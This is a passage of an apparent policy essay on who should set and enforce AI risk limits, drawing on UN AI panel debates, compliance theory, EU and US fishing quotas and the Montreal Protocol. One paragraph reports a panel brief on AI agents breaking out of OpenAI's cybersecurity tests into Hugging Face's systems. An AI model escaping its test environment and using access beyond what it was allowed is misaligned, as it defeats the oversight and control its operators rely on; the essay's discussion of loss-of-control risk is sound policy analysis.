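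Suppose one eminent researcher puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and another puts it at 0.001%. The two officials would both refuse the release if they believed the first researcher, and both allow it if they believed the second. Their moral disagreement would no longer affect the result, and whoever chose the expert would in effect have made the decision.

Averaging the estimates does not avoid the problem. The ordinary average is about 5%, so both officials would refuse. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is √(10% × 0.001%), or 0.1%, and the officials would disagree again.

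Experts on the UN panel have discussed this uncertainty in public. In September 2026, a reporter asked them about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had claimed that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity before 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Many independent academics would agree with her, but listeners cannot tell how much her employer's interests affect her view. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

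### Two bodies that inform without deciding

Bengio also leads the other main international review of the evidence. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, and asked for a summary of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. It does not recommend policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition. Its many contributors include Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread through society gradually, like earlier technologies.

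The UN panel has a more formal mandate. It must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may add short briefs on urgent topics. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

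No more than two members of the UN's AI panel may share a nationality or an institutional affiliation. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* criticises this rule because it could exclude leading researchers. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel counts for 2025, but the two countries have only four of its 40 seats. The rule trades some familiarity with frontier models for members whom more countries are likely to trust.

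The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. Ukraine abstained, and had raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American representative complained that the selection was not transparent and said that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reports. But the panel has no authority over AI, and its mandate excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons.

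In July, the panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but may get it too late to act. The panel took this point from the *International AI Safety Report*, which shares several of its contributors, including Bengio, so governments should not count agreement between the two as two independent opinions.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the latest brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was published on 21 September. It concerns an incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief explains how training can produce such behaviour and offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but makes no recommendations. It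 also does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen, so an official using the rule from the beginning of this section would still have no value for p.

The panel's leaders have also made some value judgements. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced its first report in July, its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks of the current trajectory "are too high". She may be right, but calling the risks too high depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

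Politicians can take up such findings quickly. On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, though the declaration did not oblige them to do anything. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the Secretary-General noted a call for states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

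### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could give scientists more power than this without letting them decide everything.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the acceptable risk | Who sets the number | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Politicians | Politicians | No limit |
| Delegation | Politicians | Experts | Experts can keep the number up to date |
| Default limit | Experts, subject to rejection | Experts, subject to rejection | The limit takes effect |

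If scientists only advise on the limit, the decision stays with politicians, whom voters can remove. But politicians may be able to ignore the advice without consequence, as ministers who set fishing quotas have often done. A legislature can make the advice harder to ignore by requiring ministers to publish their reasons whenever they depart from the experts' figure. Ministers could still reject the advice, but the public would see whether they doubted the science or accepted more risk.

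Under delegation, politicians choose a goal and experts work out how to meet it. The British government, for example, sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. In the valley with the smelter, parliament could decide how many extra asthma admissions it will tolerate and let doctors and chemists calculate the cap. When the doctors found harm at lower emissions, they could tighten the cap without another vote.

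Letting politicians set the goal and experts set the limit works when the experts can connect the goal to something they can measure. A parliament could demand that the yearly chance of an AI disaster stay below one in a million, but no one knows which log-perplexity, or which score on a hacking test, corresponds to that chance. The experts would have to use their own judgement. If parliament asked only for "adequate safety", they would also have to choose the acceptable risk, a moral decision that was meant to stay with parliament. They would also become an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

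The United States has used something close to a default limit to close military bases, though few members of Congress want a base closed in their own district. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress rejected none of the four lists produced between 1991 and 2005. Members could complain about the closure of their local base without having to vote for it.

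For AI, a default limit would stop companies from benefiting from delay. Under the other two arrangements, a firm that opposes a limit can keep improving its models during a long debate over the first law. Under a default limit, it would have to persuade a majority of lawmakers to overturn it. But the experts would then hold more power than voters had directly given them, and they would be using it on a question that divides their own profession. The legislature could restrict that power by setting the acceptable risk in advance and letting each limit expire after a year unless lawmakers confirmed it, though opponents would then only need to delay the confirmation vote.

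## Why would a government or a firm keep to a limit it could break?

Whoever sets a limit, the firms and governments under it may profit from breaking it. Suppose a party would gain G from a breach and has a chance p of suffering a sanction that costs it S. If it cares only about its average result, it will break the limit when

G > p × S

A smelter owner who makes an extra €1 million by exceeding the cap and has a 10% chance of being fined will ignore any fine below €10 million.

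The chance p is the product of three others: that someone detects the breach, that an official body confirms it and that political leaders respond. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of breaches, officials confirm 80% of those, and governments act on 30% of the confirmed cases:

p = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22

To deter a violation, the penalty must then exceed about 4.6 times what the party would gain from it. Better detectors would barely lower that figure, because the main weakness is the political response once a violation is detected.

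| Improvement | p | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 4.6 × G |
| Inspectors detect every breach | 0.24 | 4.2 × G |
| Officials confirm every detected breach | 0.27 | 3.7 × G |
| Governments act on 60% of confirmed breaches | 0.43 | 2.3 × G |

Legislators could instead raise S, but p × S stays the same if a sanction twice as severe is half as likely to be imposed. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. With p at 0.22, a company worth $100 billion has no financial reason to forgo a breach that would earn it more than about $22 billion.

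Japan repeatedly broke the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of the violations, but domestic politics also held it back from responding to the ones its officials knew about or suspected, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

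### When the same parties meet again

No court can reliably fine a state, so states often punish one another by refusing to cooperate further. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai writes that one simple model of this, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Imagine two rivals that have agreed to a limit on AI. In each round, each of them either keeps to the limit or breaks it. Three payoffs matter here:

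- T, the temptation, goes to a party that breaks the limit while its rival keeps to it.
- R, the reward, goes to each party when both keep to it.
- P, the punishment, goes to each party when both break it.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a party does best by breaking the limit while its rival keeps to it, and worst by keeping to it while its rival breaks it. Each party does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept to it than if both broke it.

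Repetition can change this if each party threatens to retaliate permanently after any breach. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is close to 1 for a patient party and lower for one that needs quick results or expects to lose office soon. Keeping to the limit for ever is worth R / (1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping to the limit is at least as good when

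δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If a government or firm gets 3 points in each round when everyone keeps to the limit, 5 in the round when it alone breaks the limit, and 1 in each round after that because the others stop complying, it does at least as well by complying when its discount factor is 0.5 or higher. The discount factor is the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, and the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). At 0.8, compliance is worth 15 points in total and a breach 9. At 0.4, compliance is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so the agreement collapses.

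The threat of punishment need not be written into a treaty. Dai notes that the expectation of punishment helped some American and Soviet arms agreements hold, although they had no formal enforcement clauses.

But retaliation only works if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose a breach has a chance q of winning the whole contest, after which the winner receives T for ever. The condition becomes

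δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − P) × (1 − q)]

With the same payoffs, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 if q is 20%, and to 1 if q is 50%. If q is higher still, even a perfectly patient party would break the limit, because patience also makes it value a lasting victory more. A government that believed the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement would stay ahead for good would estimate q to be very high, so whether the United States and China would keep to a limit depends heavily on whether they see AI as such a contest.

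Late discovery has a similar effect. If a party can collect T for k rounds before its rival notices, the condition is δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Two parties with a discount factor of 0.8 could sustain the agreement in the example if discovery took three rounds, but not if it took four. This is why nuclear inspectors try to time their sampling to catch a diversion early.

The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe. The victim would lose R as well, so both sides would do better to forgive the breach and start again. If both expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters them.

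### Help or punishment

All these calculations assume that parties weigh up whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that governments often do. Reconsidering every commitment takes officials' time, so they normally follow the agreed rule. Anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who feel bound by the law. Governments have also usually spent years shaping the treaty to suit their interests.

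Chayes and Chayes call states' tendency to comply a background assumption, not something they have proved, because nobody can sensibly count acts of compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, for instance, but there is no clear way to decide how much credit it should get for respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

Chayes and Chayes argue, in what is now known as the managerial theory, that deliberate violations are rare and most apparent breaches have other causes, such as ambiguity. In the 1980s, Congress insisted that American tests of space-based missile defences respect a strict reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A legal unit in the Defense Department conscientiously checked each test against its own rules, but the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar tests from the Soviet Union. An AI company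 that judges the adequacy of its own safeguards puts its rivals in much the same position as the Soviet Union was in then.

Governments also break limits because they lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Even the United States and West Germany failed to stop suppliers on their territory from contributing to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Punishing these governments would not have improved their data collection or customs controls. Chayes and Chayes add that economies take years to change, so a country that looks non-compliant today may be on its way to compliance.

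Chayes and Chayes want treaty bodies to clarify rules, pay for technical help and make behaviour more transparent. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They do not expect perfect compliance. Police on American motorways tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit, and Chayes and Chayes think most treaties can survive similar laxity. They accept that parties will be less tolerant when more is at stake. If a single breach could make an AI limit pointless, even one might be unacceptable.

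Downs and colleagues agree that compliance with treaties is generally good, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They imagine a school-board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

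Downs and colleagues argue that compliance depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country would answer a violation with two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

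Several historical cases are mostly consistent with the idea that governments keep to limits that require little of them, and that stricter limits need stronger enforcement. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%, so neither side had much reason to cheat. In trade, governments authorised sanctions only once under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a violator to block retaliation. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention an extreme case of a limit that was too weak. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

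The START treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% with little provision for punishment. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they appeared. That is plausible, but if they can explain away every deep treaty that lacks sanctions, their theory becomes very hard to refute. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

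Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Supporters of the managerial theory credit the better rule, which let inspectors examine a ship in port instead of having to catch it discharging oil. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could now also detain a ship, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Because the chance of detection and the penalty rose together, the case cannot show which mattered more, but it gives little support for doing without sanctions.

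Downs and colleagues also explain why governments might choose weak sanctions. Political leaders know that they may one day want to break a trade agreement, perhaps to protect a domestic industry in a recession. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they could still break the agreement in such a case. A government that hoped to help its own AI companies in an emergency would have the same reason to want weak penalties.

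The dispute extends to firms. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the enforcement of American environmental law and found that firms comply less when there are no meaningful sanctions. He also wanted regulators to give companies more help, which suggests that regulators can combine the two approaches by explaining rules to firms that misunderstand them and fining firms that break them knowingly.

### Does the promise change anything?

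Suppose 60 of 100 AI companies would respect a limit even without a voluntary code, and only those 60 sign one. Every signatory complies and many of the other companies do not, so the code appears to work even though it has changed nobody's behaviour. Social scientists call this a selection effect.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for it in an international rule on money. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and countries that had not signed did so in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed.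 The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions.

To separate the effect of the promise from the reasons for making it, von Stein estimated jointly which countries would sign and which would restrict payments. Her model allowed for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. For signatories, the unmeasured influences on signing and restricting had a correlation of −0.53, so those that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments. She concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

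Beth Simmons, who had compiled the data, had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein's method reduced the estimate to 13 points. In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and still restrain them later, when they are tempted to break their word. A government might also remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change.

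They dispute the statistics too. When they switched off the correction for selection in von Stein's own model, the estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16, so most of the gap came from other choices, such as how each model handled time. They then matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not, and estimated an effect of about 24 points in the year after signing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, and matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

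Even a drop of 13 percentage points would be large, because it would cut the chance of renewed restrictions from 24% to 11%. But in Simmons and Hopkins's replication, the interval around that estimate includes zero, so we cannot tell from the data whether the promise mattered. The data also concern a rule that no country could break to gain a lasting lead over its rivals. Even if the promise restrained finance ministers, a similar one might not restrain governments competing over AI.

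### Telling the explanations apart

Past limits can help to decide between these explanations, because each implies a different pattern of behaviour.

| What to look for | If help matters most | If punishment matters most | If selection explains compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the limit | Parties short of money or expertise, often where the rule is vague | Capable parties with much to gain, even where the rule is clear | Hardly any member; the parties with most to gain never join |
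| When behaviour improves | As members gain resources and experience | When sanctions become likelier or more costly | Mostly before the limit takes effect |
| What happens when the limit gets stricter | Compliance holds if help keeps pace | Compliance falls unless sanctions grow | Some members leave or reject the new limit |

A lack of sanctions is poor evidence of why governments or firms keep to a limit. It may mean that no threat was needed, that a threat worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, or that violators went unpunished. Cases in which governments changed the sanction but not the limit or the help with meeting it are more informative.

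Unlike states, which can decline to sign a treaty, firms cannot opt out of a national law, although some can move abroad. Their main chance to avoid a demanding limit is therefore while the legislature is still writing it. If lobbyists persuade lawmakers to adopt a cap that the industry already meets, compliance will be excellent from the first day. When judging firms' compliance, it helps to compare the limit that experts recommended with the one that the legislature passed.

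## When have governments kept to limits that scientists recommended?

Every year, fisheries scientists publish the largest catch they think a fish population can sustain. Politicians then set the legal limit, so the two figures can be compared.

### How scientists advise and ministers decide

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, gives the advice on catch limits in the north-east Atlantic. National institutes send it catch records and the results of research trawls. ICES scientists estimate how many fish there are and what share the fleets take, then recommend a catch for the next year. They aim for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that fishers could take indefinitely, but give "precautionary" advice under simpler rules when the data are too poor for that.

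In a simple textbook model, a population of B tonnes grows each year by

r × B × (1 − B / K)

Here K is the largest population the sea can support and r is the growth rate of a small population. Growth peaks when the population, B, is half of K. If K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, a population of 50,000 tonnes grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, so fishers can take a fifth of the fish every year without shrinking the population.

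Suppose ministers instead allow 12,000 tonnes a year, 20% too much, and never change the figure. The population shrinks by 2,000 tonnes in the first year and faster after that, and fishers catch the last of it in the fourteenth year. Now suppose scientists count the fish again each year and advise catching a fifth of them, while ministers always allow 20% more than the advice. The population settles at 40,000 tonnes and the annual catch at 9,600, only 4% below the maximum sustainable catch. Real fish populations are less predictable, but revising the limit regularly can make it much less dangerous for politicians to keep setting it above the scientists' advice.

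ICES sent the European Commission much of its advice for the 2026 quotas between 28 May and 27 June 2025. The Commission proposes quotas, consults industry and environmental groups, and negotiates with countries such as Norway that fish the same populations. Ministers from the member states then set the legal quotas in the Council of the European Union, traditionally over about three days in December. The Council must base quotas on the best available scientific advice, but must also take social and economic effects into account.

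Each country receives a fixed share of each quota, based on its past catches. A minister who wants more fish for their own country's fleet therefore usually has to argue for a higher total quota. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said that the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

### Fifteen years of European quotas

In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) compared ICES advice with the quotas ministers set for 2001 to 2015. They collected about 3,000 decisions and could match about half of them to ICES advice. They counted any amount above the advice as excess, and counted zero when ministers allowed less than ICES had advised. They then divided the total excess by the total advised catch. For example, if ICES advised 4,900 tonnes of one fish and 10,000 of another, and ministers allowed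 10,000 and 8,000, the excess would be 5,100 / 14,900, or about 34%.

On this measure, ministers exceeded the scientists' advice by an average of 20%, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers went above the advice in about seven out of ten decisions throughout the period.

The excess was largest for the countries that the advice would have required to make the largest cuts. ICES's advice would have required Spain and Portugal to cut their quotas by almost a quarter in an average year, and both received 37% more than the advice. Across all the countries, the size of the advised cut accounts for a little over half of the variation in the excess. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that stricter limits are harder to keep.

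Carpenter and colleagues could not show which ministers had pushed for the increases, because the negotiations are secret. They also had to make assumptions about how ICES's advice applied to each quota area. ICES advises on biological populations, whose ranges often don't match the areas for which politicians set quotas, and the Commission did not provide its method for converting between the two.

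Progress since then has been uneven. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) reported that the 2016 quotas were 13% above advice in total and that seven in ten again exceeded it. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, tracks a narrower set of quotas that includes those the EU has shared with the United Kingdom since Brexit. Its *Taking stock 2024* (2024) reports that the share of these quotas above advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. The average gap between quota and advice went from 20% above to 3% below, but ClientEarth lets quotas below advice offset those above it, so its average is not comparable with Carpenter's.

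The result is worse under the stricter test in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026), which judged that only 31 of 79 catch limits for 2026 followed the advice. The number had risen from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025. Some of the 46 limits that failed were within the advice, but fleets had repeatedly caught more than ICES advised in recent years and the negotiators had done nothing to prevent it. Limits also passed less often when the data were poor. Only 3 of the 20 based on precautionary advice passed, compared with 28 of the 59 based on maximum sustainable yield. Ministers seem to find uncertain advice easier to overrule, although such advice is meant to make them more careful.

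Many of the remaining breaches concern bycatch, fish that crews catch while fishing for other species. ClientEarth found that 46% of the 2024 quotas for bycatch species exceeded the advice, compared with 9% of those for target species. In an extreme case, ICES advised a 2025 catch of no more than 24 tonnes of western Baltic cod, and ministers allowed 266, according to Coalition Clean Baltic's *NGOs to EU decision makers*. Flatfish boats there also net cod, so a quota of 24 tonnes could have closed a healthy fishery to protect a collapsed one. The ministers faced a real dilemma, and they chose to keep the flatfish boats working at greater risk to the cod.

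EU ministers cannot set catch limits alone for fish that move between EU and non-EU waters. For 2026, ICES advised cutting the mackerel catch by 70%, from 576,968 to 174,357 tonnes (Saving Seafood, 2025). The EU proposed following the advice, but most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing on the region's high seas, opposed the proposal. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) predicted severe overfishing.

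A quota that matches the advice still has to be enforced at sea. A study for the Commission tested the engines of fishing vessels and found that most were more powerful than their certificates stated. EU law also requires crews to land almost everything they catch, but many still throw unwanted fish overboard without reporting it, which makes the data for next year's advice less accurate.

Even so, European overfishing has fallen a lot. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that fleets were overfishing about 67% of the fully assessed populations in the north-east Atlantic in the mid-2000s. It puts the share at 20% for 2023 and, in another passage, at 31% for 2024. The total weight of adult fish rose by about 37% between 2003 and 2022, though fish populations in the Baltic, where environmental conditions have also been poor, did not recover significantly.

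These figures depend on the same science as the advice, and some scientists think the advice allows too much fishing. Researchers at GEOMAR, an ocean research centre in Kiel, argued in the journal *Science* that official assessments systematically overestimate the number of fish (GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025)). In a press release published by idw, their lead author, Rainer Froese, calls for an institution as independent as a central bank to set catch limits. The Thünen Institute, another German research centre, points out in its fact check *Has European fisheries management systematically failed* that Froese's team selected several examples of EU management. An independent body would stop ministers from raising catch limits above the scientific advice, but it would not correct advice that was already too high.

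### A legal ceiling in the United States

In the United States, eight regional councils, whose members include people from the fishing industry, draw up the fishing rules for federal waters. In 1996, Congress required them to end overfishing but left them considerable freedom over how. It took away much of that freedom with the *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Reauthorization Act of 2006* (2007), which requires each council to set annual catch limits that "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of its scientific committee or a peer review. A council can still choose a lower limit. The requirement applied to all federally managed fisheries by the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*.

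In its annual *Status of Stocks* reports, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which oversees the councils, found overfishing in 17% of the populations it could assess in 2007 and about 6% in 2023, a fall of roughly two thirds. On the Commission's figures, European overfishing fell by between a half and 70% over a similar period without a binding scientific ceiling, so the American decline does not show that the ceiling caused the improvement. The United States has a much better record than Europe, but it was clearly far ahead before the new rule took effect. These comparisons are rough because the two authorities use different definitions and lists.

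Several other explanations are plausible. The 1996 law had already required councils to write plans for rebuilding depleted populations, and some of those plans were starting to work. The 2006 law also set rules for programmes that give fishers a share of the catch through renewable permits of up to ten years, so they can gain if the fish recover. NOAA's list of populations changed as scientists assessed more of them. Most of these fish live in the waters of one country, so the councils seldom have to bargain with a foreign government, as the EU does over mackerel. Congress changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the ceiling.

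Because of the ceiling, an American council cannot lawfully respond to an unwelcome recommendation by adding 20%, and anyone harmed by an excessive limit can challenge it in court. People who want a higher catch therefore have to influence the recommendation itself. The councils appoint the members of their scientific committees, who may be government employees, academics or independent experts, so they could try to choose scientists who tend to give higher figures. The law requires committee members to disclose their financial interests, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. European governments could try to influence ICES advice through the questions they ask it to answer. ClientEarth's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* attributes some of the weaknesses of the advice to those requests.

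Politicians can also get around the ceiling or try to repeal it. In 2017 the Department of Commerce extended the recreational season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from 3 days to 42, although it expected anglers to exceed the catch limit and delay the population's recovery. A year later the House of Representatives passed a bill with a section on "modifications to the annual catch limit requirement" (US House of Representatives' *Strengthening Fishing Communities and Increasing Flexibility in Fisheries Management Act*), but the Senate never passed it. Opponents of the ceiling needed to win votes in both chambers, whereas a European minister who dislikes the advice needs only enough support at the December meeting.

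### The ozone treaty, step by step

Governments did better with the ozone layer, although scientists could not compel them to act. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but that cut was too small to stop chlorine from accumulating.

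The treaty's first limit was therefore inadequate, but the negotiators had included a requirement that the parties review the limits at least every four years, using the work of expert panels. Atmospheric scientists calculate how much chlorine the air would contain under different phase-out dates. Other researchers study how ozone loss affects health and nature. A separate panel on technology and costs includes many engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, who can judge whether a refrigerator manufacturer needs more time. These engineers have the same conflict of interest as AI researchers who work for developers, but they sit alongside competitors and government experts who can contradict them.

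Governments then decide whether to change the limits. They can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers through an *adjustment*, which needs no new ratification. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial countries. The new limit normally binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFC production in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

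Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The US Senate did not approve the amendment until 2022. For AI, lowering an agreed cap on training compute would resemble an adjustment, and switching to a new kind of measurement would resemble an amendment. Developers' methods change so quickly that both might be needed within a few years.

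The Protocol also gave countries an economic reason to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and later restricted imports of some products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the limits anyway. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs therefore lost many of its customers, and its factories could no longer buy CFCs from members. The negotiators wanted to stop production from moving to non-member countries, which would have hurt firms in member countries without helping the ozone layer.

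China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol if they had to pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals themselves. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra costs of complying in developing ones. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment, for example, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory's ordinary expenses. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on its executive committee, so donors cannot run it alone. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

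A committee of ten parties examines suspected breaches. A government can report itself, which would make little sense if punishment always followed. Russia did so in 1995, when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties made financial help conditional on a plan for phasing out the chemicals and restricted Russia's exports of them. Russia objected to the restrictions but kept negotiating, and its factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign donors paid to close them. Chayes and Chayes could cite the money as support for their view, and Downs and colleagues could cite the export restrictions. The case doesn't favor either view, because Russia was both short of funds and under pressure.

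Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Governments have eliminated almost 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it was created to control. The parties' 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

A common objection is that ozone was an easy case. A few companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's total. Governments could regulate a few factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners. The big producers also expected to sell the replacements, so a ban could hurt smaller competitors more.

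In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. On those figures, cutting CFCs was the United States' best choice whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett emphasised this in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), though he also gave the Protocol's trade restrictions much of the credit for bringing in other countries.

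But cheap substitutes were not ready when governments signed. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation became a prospect again. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a review led by NASA found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would stop making CFCs. Electronics manufacturers had considered a CFC solvent essential for cleaning circuit boards, but several discovered they could use water or skip the cleaning. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the limits drove much of this innovation, and that the technology panel spread the results among firms.

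The treaty that covers CFCs also covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide that farmers used to sterilise soil. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. Some American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no affordable alternative. The United States obtained an exemption for 2005 for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, and it kept requesting smaller exemptions for another decade. The panels, trade rules and procedure for breaches were the same as for CFCs, but the limit held less well where the substitute was worse. The objection is therefore partly right, because affordable substitutes made it much easier for governments to keep to the limits. But many of those substitutes appeared because governments had committed to the limits.

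### The CFC-11 case

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned almost all production of CFCs worldwide, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Old foam still leaked the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly.

Scientists can check this without visiting a factory. The amount of CFC-11 in the air changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight destroys, so

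emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total

Suppose, in round figures, that the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of the gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it a year, or 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by 55,000 tonnes in a year, people must have emitted the other 55,000. If it falls by only 40,000, they must have emitted 70,000.

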